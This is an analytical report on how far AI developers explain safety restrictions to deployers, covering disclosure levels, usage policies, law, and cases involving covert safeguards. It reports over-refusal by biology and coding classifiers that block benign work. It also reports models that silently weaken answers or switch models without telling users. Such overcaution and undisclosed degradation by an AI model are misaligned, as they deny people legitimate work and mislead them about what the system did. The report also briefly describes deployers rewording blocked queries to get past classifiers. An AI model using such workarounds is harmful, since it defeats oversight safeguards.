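# How much AI developers should tell deployers about why a safety restriction exists

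## What is a safety restriction, and what would it mean to explain it?

A safety restriction is a limit that an AI developer places on the use of its model to reduce harm. The developer might forbid customers from using the model to design weapons, add a filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens, or sell the most capable version only to organisations it has checked. It also decides whether to announce each limit, whether to give a reason, and how full that reason should be. These choices most affect the companies and public bodies that build on the model, because they have to work within the limits and often have to help enforce them.

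### From developer to end user

The developer trains the model and sets the terms on which others use it. A deployer is a company or public body that uses the model in its own product or work, usually by sending requests to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API). The end user is the person who uses the deployer's product.

Suppose that a small software company sells an AI laboratory assistant to universities and biotechnology firms. Their scientists ask it to plan experiments, summarise papers or work out why a cell culture died. The company pays a developer for access to the model behind the assistant, and the developer restricts what the model will answer about biology, because knowledge that helps people make vaccines can also help them make weapons. The scientists deal with the company and not the developer, so the company hears their complaints when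 the assistant will not answer.

Real deployers face a similar situation. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter, which cut biology blocks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, so a laboratory assistant built on Fable 5 would run into the filter constantly. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research.

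The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, calls the software company a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into its own system. The Act reserves "deployer" for whoever uses the finished system professionally, such as the university. This report uses "deployer" for both, because both have to work under the developer's rules.

According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), developers generally have more technical expertise, while the businesses further down this chain know more about the setting in which people use the model and depend on the developer to tell them about its limitations. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes the same gap for companies that modify a model by training it further or building tools around it. These companies may miss risks they create if they know too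 little about the underlying model, and the developer cannot predict every modification. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers pass the necessary information down the chain and that deployers ask for more when they need it. That information clearly includes a model's known weaknesses, but people disagree about whether it includes the reason for a restriction.

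### Contract terms, technical safeguards and limits on access

Most developers put some restrictions into a contract. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) counted 127 distinct prohibitions across 30 developers' usage policies, the written rules on permitted and prohibited uses that customers accept. A developer can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. The laboratory-assistant company's contract might forbid it to help anyone make a biological weapon, or to let its own customers do so.

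A technical safeguard acts on the model's responses. In Fable 5, a classifier (a smaller automated system) checks each request and stops the model from answering if it detects restricted biology. The developer can also limit who gets access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted and gives Fable safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas.

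These restrictions need very different amounts of help from the deployer, and contract terms need the most. The developer may see the requests that pass through its servers, but it does not see what a scientist does with the answer, and Klyman judges usage policies difficult to enforce in practice. Contract terms may still work, because, as Klyman points out in a companion post, most companies are not bad actors and may keep to a clear policy even where enforcement has gaps.

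A classifier, by contrast, can block a request without anyone's agreement, but the deployer decides what happens next. It can pass the refusal on to the scientist or arrange for a less capable Claude model to answer, which Anthropic allows and documents. It can also work around the block, by automatically rewriting the question until the classifier lets it through or by sending the question to another developer's model that has no such filter. A fair retry can be hard to distinguish from a workaround. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for end users, tells people who hit the same block again that editing the earlier message often helps. A deployer that reworded ten thousand blocked questions a day would also be editing messages, but it might be defeating the purpose of the block.

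Limits on access fall somewhere in between. The developer can turn an applicant away without the applicant's help, but once it lets an organisation in, it relies on that organisation's conduct, because it cannot easily tell from the outside whether, for example, a researcher there shares a password. In OpenAI's application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the customer promises that its answers are true and that it will use the models only for the research it described. The terms also call for a named person to oversee access and for notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse.

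Compliance means doing what a restriction requires, including in cases its wording does not settle, and not working around it. Compliance can vary only where the deployer has a choice. An explanation will not change whether a classifier fires, but it could change whether the laboratory-assistant company builds a rewording tool, how carefully it watches its own customers, and whether it reports something that looks wrong.

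### Five levels of disclosure

How much the developer tells the company can range from nothing to everything it knows. Five levels cover the range.

1. **Hidden restriction.** The developer makes the model give vague or weakened answers about viruses and tells no one. To the company, the model simply looks bad at virology. Its engineers may spend weeks adjusting their own software to fix a fault that is not there.
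2. **Visible restriction without a reason.** The company receives a clear refusal and nothing else. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for deployers, describes a case of this kind: when a refusal fits none of the named categories, the fields for category and explanation both come back empty, and permanently so.
3. **General category of reason.** The refusal carries a label such as "bio". Anthropic's guide glosses it in one line: "The request could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods." The company now knows the area of concern, though not how serious the concern is or what exactly prompted it.
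4. **Specific hazard and its consequences.** Here the developer states what it fears. In its August 2026 announcement Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 beats experts at some highly complex biological tasks, that it could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they could find nowhere else, and that the result could be catastrophic.
5. **Full evidence and mechanism.** The company also gets the tests behind that judgement: the tasks, the scores, the steps of weapon-making in which the model's help made a difference, and where the classifier draws its line. Developers publish some evidence in system cards, the documents in which they report a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Level 5 would go further and hold nothing back.

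A level describes what a particular message tells a particular reader, so one developer can explain the same restriction at several levels at once. At the laboratory-assistant company, an engineer who sees only the "bio" label gets a level 3 explanation of a block, while a colleague who has read the announcement gets a level 4 explanation of the same block. Publishing a reason therefore doesn't guarantee that it reaches the people who decide how the product behaves.

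The step from level 1 to level 2 differs in kind from the later steps. At level 1 the developer hides the existence of a restriction, while at level 2 it hides only the reason for it. These do different damage, though people call both "secrecy". A company that does not know about a restriction cannot comply with it or defy it, and cannot warn its scientists that an answer may be incomplete. A company that knows about the restriction but not the reason can do all of this. It can also test around the gap, choose another model for virology, and tell customers what to expect, but it has no way to judge the restriction.

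A developer can also explain a restriction but hide when it applies. For example, it might publish a thorough account of why it limits biology answers, yet never indicate that the limit has affected a particular answer. So if deployers react angrily to a hidden restriction, that is poor evidence of what happens when a developer announces a restriction and withholds only the reason.

### Pretext

The levels measure how much a developer says, not whether it is true. A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real or main one. It can occur at any level above 2, since at level 2 the developer states no reason. A pretext would be hard to give at level 5, because the developer would have to invent or distort evidence, but at level 3 one misleading word is enough.

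Suppose the developer tells the laboratory-assistant company that it blocks virology for fear of weapons, when it actually plans to sell a laboratory assistant of its own. This is plausible, because Klyman found that developers use their usage policies to keep out competitors and particular industries. A block can also serve both safety and commercial purposes. Anthropic's Fable models block some requests for help with building large language models. In the guide for deployers, Anthropic explains this block by its commercial terms, which restrict help with competing models. The help page for end users lists it with the biology and cybersecurity blocks, after an introduction about cyberattacks and bioweapons. The safety reason is not necessarily a pretext, but someone who read only the help page could easily misunderstand the block's purpose.

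A developer may also give a pretext for protective reasons. If it found that its model had an alarming ability in virology, it might prefer not to advertise this and instead tell deployers that the model's virology answers are unreliable. That explanation would be false, and it would also mislead deployers about what to do. A deployer that believed it might add a note asking scientists to double-check the answers, which would do nothing to stop someone who wants a weapon.

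### What a reason might do

A reason might motivate the deployer to uphold the restriction. The laboratory-assistant company loses some goodwill with every blocked answer and has to spend money to watch for misuse. If its managers think the developer is just being too cautious, they have little reason to do more than the contract can force them to do. They may pay for the monitoring, though, if they believe that a leak could help someone start an epidemic.

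A reason can also help the deployer apply the rule to cases that nobody foresaw. Say the developer restricts toxicology, and a scientist who has spilled a toxin asks the assistant how to clean the bench. If the developer is worried about weapons, the question is harmless, and the assistant can sensibly pass it to a less capable model. If the developer is worried that the model makes mistakes about toxicology, a less capable model is the worst choice, and the assistant should direct the scientist to the safety officer. The deployer, unlike the developer, knows that its users have to clean up spills, but because the rule is worded the same way in both cases, it needs the reason to work out which response is right.

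A deployer can also use the reason to check whether the restriction is justified and whether it is too broad. Anthropic admits that its biology classifier includes a safety margin, which blocks some requests that are very likely benign, and it asks users to report wrongly blocked work so that it can narrow the filter. The laboratory-assistant company could make a better case if it knew what the filter was meant to catch. Checking probably requires more disclosure than the other uses of a reason. A plain statement of the hazard may be enough to motivate a company or guide it through an unusual case, but at level 4 the company still has to take the developer's word that the hazard is real.

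Knowing the reason could also make a deployer less compliant. The laboratory-assistant company may read that the restriction exists to stop bioterrorists, look at its customer list of universities and drug firms, and conclude that the rule is meant for somebody else. It would often be right about the individual scientist. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause high friction for researchers whose work is beneficial. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, which would make a respectable customer list weaker protection than it seems. A company told only that the restriction exists to stop bioterrorists would miss this.

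The argument for telling deployers why a restriction exists is that they will comply less if they do not know the real reason. They will attribute the rule to over-caution or commercial interest, and they will misjudge the cases its wording leaves open.

The objection to explaining a restriction is that the reason may be an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. A developer that explains exactly what its model could help someone do also tells attackers what to look for. On this view, a developer must sometimes withhold the reason, even if some deployers then take the restriction less seriously.

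## What do developers tell deployers now, and what does the law require?

Developers tell deployers much more about what they must not do than about why. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish lists of prohibited uses, usually with a one-line reason or none. Any fuller explanation tends to be in an announcement or a system card that the deployer may never read. The main European and American rules require developers to disclose their restrictions, and some require them to disclose dangers, but developers rarely have to say which danger each restriction is meant to address.

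### Three restrictions compared

Many developers restrict work on weapons, the use of a model's answers to train other models, and medical or other professional advice. The table compares these rules in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and, for Gemini models, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). The numbers refer to the five levels of disclosure.

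| Restriction | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Long, detailed ban; no specific reason (level 2) | Ban under the heading "Protect people" (level 3) | No mention of weapons; bans on violence and terrorism without a reason (level 2) |
| Training other models | Ban unless Anthropic authorises it; no reason (level 2) | Ban for substitutes for OpenAI's models; safety reason (between 3 and 4) | Ban for competing models; no reason (level 2) |
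| Medical advice | A qualified person must review it; general reason (level 3) | A licensed professional must be involved; "Protect people" (level 3) | Ban on medical advice and clinical use; no reason (level 2) |

Anthropic's weapons rule, in a policy that ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to 12 November 2026, covers everything from drones to fire-control software. It also forbids changing a biological agent to make it more lethal or harder to detect. Few readers will wonder why a company objects to bioweapons, but they cannot learn from the policy whether Anthropic thinks its models could make a real difference to somebody building one. OpenAI gives a reason for its weapons ban, "Everyone has a right to safety and security", but it gives the same reason for its bans on real-money gambling and on testing its systems uninvited. Google leaves weapons out of its list, though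 its bans on facilitating terrorism, violence and illegal activity would catch most weapons work. That omission used to be normal. When Klyman compared 30 developers' policies in 2024, only seven named weapons, while 26 named misinformation or disinformation.

OpenAI gives its most specific reason for its rule on training other models with its outputs. It argues that capable models need safeguards in proportion to their risks, and that a model trained on its outputs can acquire the abilities without the safeguards. This is a recognisable hazard, although OpenAI doesn't say what harm might follow. The rule does not quite match the reason. It covers models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's own, so a competitor with excellent safeguards would still need permission, while a company training an unprotected model for a purpose OpenAI doesn't serve might not. OpenAI may well want to protect both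 safety and its market, but a deployer that notices the mismatch could suspect that the safety reason is a pretext. Google gives no reason for its ban on models that "compete" with its services, but the word makes its commercial interest fairly clear.

The rules on medical advice show how a missing reason can leave a deployer unsure what to do. Anthropic lets a hospital use its models for diagnosis if a qualified person reviews the result first and the patient learns that AI was involved. It explains that such uses can affect people's health, rights and livelihoods. Google bans any use of the Gemini API "in clinical practice", with no exception for a doctor who checks the answers. Its terms warn elsewhere that its services may be inaccurate, so a hospital might guess that Google is worried about accuracy and ask why a doctor's review would not be enough. But the clause banning clinical use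 also mentions medical-device regulators, and if Google is mainly concerned about them, a review might not help.

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. These developers usually cannot see what people do with the model, so they depend more heavily on the licence. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, requires users to follow a separate Prohibited Uses Policy. Its licence also forbids them to use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. This ban is broader than OpenAI's, and the licence includes no reason for it. By contrast, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released its Kimi K2 model under a *Modified MIT License* (2025) that grants permission to use it "without restriction". According to Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, Moonshot's only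 addition to the standard licence was a requirement that very large commercial users credit the model.

Google explains its robotics restriction much better, giving a level 4 explanation in the Gemini API terms. It says that it has not tested its robotics models with every make of hardware and that they may behave unpredictably, and it asks customers to keep them out of settings where a malfunction could kill or injure someone. Google may explain this restriction more fully than the one on weapons because it concerns the product's faults rather than its dangerous abilities. Describing faults also protects a developer if somebody sues, while describing dangerous abilities may help an attacker and alarm customers.

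### What a deployer learns from a refusal

Engineers at the laboratory-assistant company may never read the usage policy, but they will see refusals every day. Anthropic labels many of its refusals by subject, as the "bio" label shows. Google's *Safety settings* lists four codes for blocked requests, including one for prohibited content and one for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round the safeguards. Another Google guide, *Safety and content filters*, has codes for "unspecified" and "other" reasons, with a note beside "other" that Gemini does not support every language. A deployer whose users keep receiving that code cannot tell whether they have triggered a safety rule or written in a language Gemini does not support, so it does not know whether to watch them more closely or translate their questions.

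Google is clearer about some of its limits. Its *Understand and configure safety settings* names child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as severe harms against which every Gemini model has protections that deployers cannot switch off. Google asks deployers to use their own judgement in adjusting the filters for milder harms, such as harassment, which are off by default on recent models.

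OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide to its biology and chemistry safeguards, explains penalties in far more detail than reasons. If a deployer's requests repeatedly score as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. A deployer can reduce the risk of a full cutoff by attaching an anonymous identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person instead. OpenAI also asks the deployer to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The section headed "Why we're doing this" mostly describes which users OpenAI may block, and refers readers to a blog post for more on its approach to biology.

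OpenAI cannot easily compel the help it is asking for. It recommends the identifiers but does not require them, and deployers can choose how carefully to police new accounts. The threat of losing access gives every deployer some reason to cooperate, but less if the deployer thinks OpenAI will never notice a failure to do so.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* ties the company's safeguards to its own risk ratings, which are High for GPT-5.6 Cyber and Critical for GPT-6 Cyber. To find out what the company fears, readers have to look up those ratings in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's document on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* offers people whose requests fail advice but hardly any explanation. It advises biologists to focus on safety or prevention and leave out procedural detail they do not need. A deployer could pass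 this advice on to its scientists but could not tell them why the detail matters.

Anthropic gave more explanation in its public announcement about Fable 5 in August 2026 than in the weapons rule that deployers accept. To support its claim that bioweapons are a current concern, it cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. The rule includes neither the claim nor the assessment.

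### What developers disclose about enforcement

Developers have disclosed even less about how they enforce their rules. Klyman reports figures from the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers scored ten leading developers on openness. All ten disclosed what they prohibited. Three disclosed how they enforced those prohibitions, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them.

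The large developers now at least describe how they enforce their rules. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page, the company combines automated and human review, notifies people when it confirms a violation, and lets them appeal if it restricts their accounts. Anthropic lists its possible penalties and adds that a blocked request does not in itself mean a violation occurred, which should reassure an honest deployer. Developers nevertheless became less open overall according to the 2025 edition of the index, in which the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to about 40. The fall is weak evidence about restrictions in particular, because the researchers had also revised their questions and the score covers matters such as training data and computing power.

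Public terms may also differ from the terms an important customer gets. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for some governments, and OpenAI grants exceptions case by case. Klyman warns that private deals can mislead regulators and the public about how people use a model. Private deals could also contain better explanations of the restrictions, which a comparison of public documents would miss.

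### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. Suppose a firm uses such a model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys it. The Act classes this use as high-risk, so under Article 13 the firm must give the employer instructions for use that cover the tool's purpose, its accuracy and the human oversight it needs. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, in which the tool could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, so a list of orders alone would not be enough.

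Article 26 requires the employer, in turn, to take measures to use the tool according to the instructions. But if the employer has reason to think that the tool could be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must inform the firm and the authorities and suspend use. An employer is much better able to notice such a danger if it knows what the instructions are meant to prevent.

Article 13 binds the firm that supplies the high-risk system, so it covers the developer of the underlying model only if the developer supplies such a system itself. The duties were originally to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

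Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal obligations. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers for breaches began a year later. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, the technical requirements for integrating it, its licence and its acceptable use policy. The annex does not require developers to give their reasons for that policy. Klyman points out that the Act also does not require developers to enforce their policies or to prohibit any particular use.

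The wording is broad enough that an ability to help with weapons could count as a "capability", which a developer would have to disclose. But a developer has a decent case for leaving out how well the model designs viruses, because the laboratory-assistant company can probably integrate the model and obey the law without knowing that. Article 53 also lets developers protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and it does not require them to explain what they have withheld.

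Deployers may get a little more information under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Developers that sign its transparency chapter agree to answer a downstream company's request for further information, normally within 14 days, if the company needs it to understand the model or meet its obligations. The laboratory-assistant company could try asking what the virology filter is for. Developers of open-source models are exempt from Article 53(1)(b), unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

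A deployer's paperwork can satisfy these categories without explaining much. DataRobot sells an AI platform, and its *AI Policy* has a section called "GPAI Downstream Information". The entry for Anthropic contains only links to Anthropic's public pages, and the link under "Copyright Policy" leads to the usage policy. DataRobot may receive more in private, but a reader of that list would have to search for the reason behind any given restriction.

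### California, New York and Colorado

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. When they release a new model, they must publish a report that includes any generally applicable restrictions on its use. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as the risk that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. A deployer may therefore find restrictions and risks in the same report and can often guess which restriction addresses which risk, but the developer does not have to explain the connection.

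SB 53 lets a developer remove information from the documents the law requires if that is necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. It might write, for example, that it left out certain test results because they would show which steps of weapon-making the model makes easier. This duty applies only to information removed from those documents, so it does not require a developer that blocks virology questions to explain the block.

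The same law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This could cover some pretexts. Suppose again that a developer hides an alarming ability in virology by calling the model's answers unreliable. A prosecutor could argue that this misleads people about a catastrophic risk. The developer could reply that its statement was about accuracy, not risk, and it is hard to predict who would win.

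New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 let developers redact their published safety plans without explaining the redactions to the public, although state officials could ask for a nearly complete copy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act largely follows California's SB 53, including its approach to redaction.

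Colorado's AI Act of 2024 targeted discrimination in decisions such as those about jobs and loans. It would have required developers to tell deployers how a system should and should not be used, what its known limitations were, and what risks of discrimination it carried. Colorado delayed the Act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions that is due to take effect in January 2027. The 2024 Act would have let developers withhold trade secrets, or information that would create a security risk, from deployers without telling them or giving a basis for doing so, although a deployer that withheld a trade secret from a consumer would have had to do both.

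### Instructions and warnings

American product liability law, under which people can sue over unsafe products, distinguishes instructions for using a product safely from warnings about its dangers, which let people take care or decide not to use it. Usage policies tend not to separate the two. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a product can be defective because it lacks either instructions or warnings.

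Instructions and warnings cannot always replace each other. Someone told only to use a floor adhesive with good ventilation may think the problem is the smell, and open a window but leave the stove's pilot light burning, unaware that the vapour can explode. In *Burch v. Amsterdam Corp.* (1976), a District of Columbia court considered an accident much like this. The label told users to keep the adhesive away from flames, but the court held that a jury could still find the label inadequate. A warning without an instruction can also fail, because a person may know that the vapour is explosive but not how much ventilation is enough.

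Most of the terms that deployers accept are instructions, such as "Do not use this model in clinical practice", rather than warnings, such as "This model sometimes invents drug doses". A hospital given only that instruction might let the model draft discharge letters, reasoning that paperwork is not clinical practice, and the letters could contain wrong doses.

The comparison is limited partly because courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed, but did not resolve the question for models in general. Warnings also work best against accidents, because the reader usually wants to avoid the harm, while someone planning a poisoning wants to cause it. A warning about a model's dangerous abilities would have to work through the deployer, which could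 watch for such a person, but that person might read the warning too.

### Is a deployer like a doctor?

Product liability law also has a rule for products that reach people through an expert. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most US states accept, the maker of a prescription drug usually fulfils its duty to warn by warning the doctor, even if it never warns the patient directly. The boxed warning on a drug's label is written mainly for doctors. Courts reason that the doctor understands the risks, knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. They have made exceptions where that reasoning fails. In some mass vaccination programmes, for example, no doctor weighed the risks for each person, so courts held that the manufacturer had to make sure warnings reached the people being vaccinated.

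Like the doctor, a deployer stands between the developer and the end user. The laboratory-assistant company can decide who gets an account and notice when a customer's questions change.

The comparison with doctors is weak in other ways. A doctor has years of training and a licence, while a small software company may employ no virologists. A doctor considers one patient at a time, while the company's software may pass on thousands of questions a day that no employee reads. The doctor also owes a professional duty to the patient, who is the person the drug might hurt. The laboratory-assistant company's customers want fewer blocked answers, and the people a biological weapon would kill are probably not its customers.

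A company that buys raw materials may be a closer match for a deployer. Suppliers of hazardous materials can sometimes rely on the buyer to warn the people who will handle the materials. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about asbestos, the California Supreme Court held that the supplier must either warn the buyer adequately or sell to a sophisticated buyer that it knows is aware, or should be aware, of the specific danger. The supplier must also actually and reasonably rely on the buyer to pass the warning on. The buyer does not have to be a professional like a doctor.

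Whether courts would apply either rule to AI is an open question. If they did, a developer could not rely on a deployer to warn users about a risk it had not disclosed to the deployer. Similarly, a drug maker that told doctors never to prescribe a drug with grapefruit juice, without mentioning that the combination could stop the heart, could hardly blame the doctors for not warning their patients.

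### What is left to the developer

For most restrictions, a developer can lawfully stop at level 2. The EU requires it to hand over its usage policy and California requires it to publish its general restrictions, but neither requires it to give reasons. The larger developers must also publish some information about catastrophic risks, but they can put it in a separate part of the report from the restrictions or on another page.

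The law is stricter about false reasons than about missing ones. SB 53 penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that gives no reason for a restriction makes no statement that could mislead. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to explain less. Product liability gives developers a reason to explain more, because a developer that leaves out a warning may have to pay for the resulting harm. That incentive is weak while it remains unclear whether product liability law applies to models.

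The developer also decides where to give the reason, whether in the refusal message or in a contract that only the deployer's lawyer reads. It could tell vetted customers more than it tells the public. No law requires it to check that anyone understood the reason.

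## What happened when AI restrictions or their reasons were withheld?

The law lets developers say little about why they restrict a model, but some customers objected loudly in 2025 and 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced and explained a safeguard but hid when it was active. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in a letter that gave no details of the danger. In a fourth dispute, the Pentagon knew why Anthropic limited military use of Claude and rejected the limits anyway. Nobody imposed the same restrictions on similar customers with a fuller explanation, so it is unclear how much of the reaction in these cases came from the missing information.

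### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, most of its new safeguards were visible to users. If a classifier flagged a risky question about biology or cybersecurity, Anthropic's apps passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. But the 319-page system card also described a safeguard that users could not see, against using Fable to develop frontier language models. Anthropic soon replaced that passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original. Fable would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by adjusting the request or the model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

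Anthropic disclosed both this safeguard and the reason for it. In the card's original passage, Anthropic explained that recent models could speed up their own development. It added that a technical barrier would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate" its terms, which already banned building competing models with Claude. Readers of the card therefore knew roughly what the restriction covered, but they could not know whether it had weakened a particular answer. The reason given in the card falls somewhere between levels 3 and 4 on the disclosure scale, while each weakened answer stayed at level 1.

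This gave users reason to doubt far more than 0.03% of answers. If an engineer asked Fable to review code for training a model across many chips and got a mediocre review, the engineer could not tell whether Fable was bad at the task or the safeguard had fired. Nobody outside Anthropic could check its estimate of how rarely the safeguard fired. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, imagined Claude telling an Alzheimer's researcher that it was "becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part". The card described a narrower target, such as the systems for training large models and the design of AI chips, but a medical researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard had been limited to that target.

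The protest began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that it came from both open-source researchers, who often criticise Anthropic, and AI safety experts, who usually side with it. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in an "under the table fashion". Willison disliked both having a model that "silently corrupts its replies" and the reason for the restriction, which he found "pretty science-fiction".

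Anthropic backed down the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. The restriction stayed in place, but according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as revised on 11 June, the company's apps send flagged requests to an Opus model and tell the user which model answered. Deployers who use the API get a refusal with a labelled reason, as they do for biology questions, so they can count how often the safeguard is triggered and complain about mistakes.

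Fable's other safeguards offer a rough comparison, because Anthropic launched them on the same day and they interfered with much more work. On Terminal-Bench, a test of practical coding, Fable hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of its attempts. Users complained about these safeguards too, and even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called them "a little too trigger-happy". But the critics Goldman quotes used the word "sabotage" only for the hidden safeguard, which suggests that secrecy angered people more than inconvenience did. The test isn't clean, though, because the hidden safeguard was aimed at AI researchers' own work, and they know how to make themselves heard online. Some developers had also complained earlier in the year that Anthropic had quietly made its coding tool worse, so they may have trusted the company less.

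### Why critics suspected a commercial motive

Anthropic gave several reasons for the safeguard within a few days. The first card mentions models that accelerate their own development. The revised card is more specific and more tentative. In it, Anthropic expresses concern that Claude could help other developers build systems as dangerous as its own, perhaps without adequate safeguards, but says it is uncertain how severe this risk is. Both versions also refer to the terms of service. On 11 June, a spokesperson added national security as a reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company did not want Claude to help adversaries of the United States optimise their chips, for example.

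All of these reasons could be true at once, but they would justify different rules. A rule aimed at careless developers could have exempted a competitor with excellent safeguards, and one aimed at foreign adversaries could have exempted American laboratories. The terms of service explain why Anthropic was entitled to restrict this work, but not what harm the restriction would prevent. According to the card, the safeguard depended on the subject of a request and not on who sent it, so it would hinder any competitor, which a company protecting its lead would also want. But Anthropic may have chosen a broad rule for practical reasons, since a sender's carefulness is hard for a classifier to determine from a request about training infrastructure.

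Anthropic's confidential filing to go public, little more than a week before the launch, added to the suspicion, as did its continued use of its best model for its own frontier research. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that this would advance the frontier while increasing the imbalance of power. He proposed that the leading laboratory stop using its top model for frontier research and that everyone else have access to it. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, wrote that the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status" of the argument that companies hype AI safety to justify monopoly. Anthropic's wording also added to the suspicion, because elsewhere in the revised card it calls the first version its "competitive use safeguards".

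The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thinks that Anthropic probably had both safety and competition in mind, and that either would be a legitimate reason to keep others from using its models this way. He still calls the secrecy a serious mistake. His objection is only to hiding the restriction, whereas Howard would presumably have objected to the visible version as well.

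Anthropic's reasons for hiding the safeguard are less clear. In its apology, the company mentioned a "tradeoff" but did not say what it had weighed against openness. It may have thought that secrecy would make the safeguard harder to evade. A competitor who sees a block can immediately rephrase the question or try another model, but might not notice a slightly worse answer. The spokesperson also warned that users might see more false alarms as Anthropic refined the classifiers. That would make sense if Anthropic needed to block a wider range of requests now that people could see which ones got through.

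But Anthropic had already given up much of this advantage by announcing the safeguard. A large laboratory trying to copy its methods would probably read the system card, and could compare Fable's answers with those of other models. A small company with an honest reason to ask about training infrastructure would be less likely to do either. Anthropic deserves some credit for the announcement, because its critics learned of the safeguard from the company's own document.

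This is weak evidence about compliance, because customers could hardly resist a safeguard without knowing when it was triggered. Goldman and Quiroz-Gutierrez report angry posts but no customers leaving or evading the safeguard. The visible version of the safeguard gives deployers a clearer choice between accepting a block and working around it.

### ChatGPT's switch to a stricter model

OpenAI had a similar quarrel with ChatGPT users nine months earlier, although it too had announced its plan in advance. On 2 September 2025 it said it would start sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models such as GPT-5, which work through a problem before they answer. Bellan (2025) reports in *OpenAI to route sensitive conversations to GPT-5, introduce parental controls* that OpenAI was responding to several recent cases in which ChatGPT had failed to detect mental distress. A teenager, Adam Raine,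 had died by suicide after discussing his plans with ChatGPT.

Later that month, subscribers who had chosen one model noticed that another was answering some of their messages. They could not turn this off, and ChatGPT did not make clear when it happened. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a post complaining of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked" (reproduced in Willison, 2025).

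OpenAI's published reason was narrower than the rule it was now applying. The Decoder points out that OpenAI had first presented the routing as a protection for people in "acute distress", whereas Turley described it as covering "sensitive and emotional topics". Someone writing about an old friend's funeral might be on an emotional topic but in no danger, and could be surprised to get a different model even if they had read and agreed with the September announcement.

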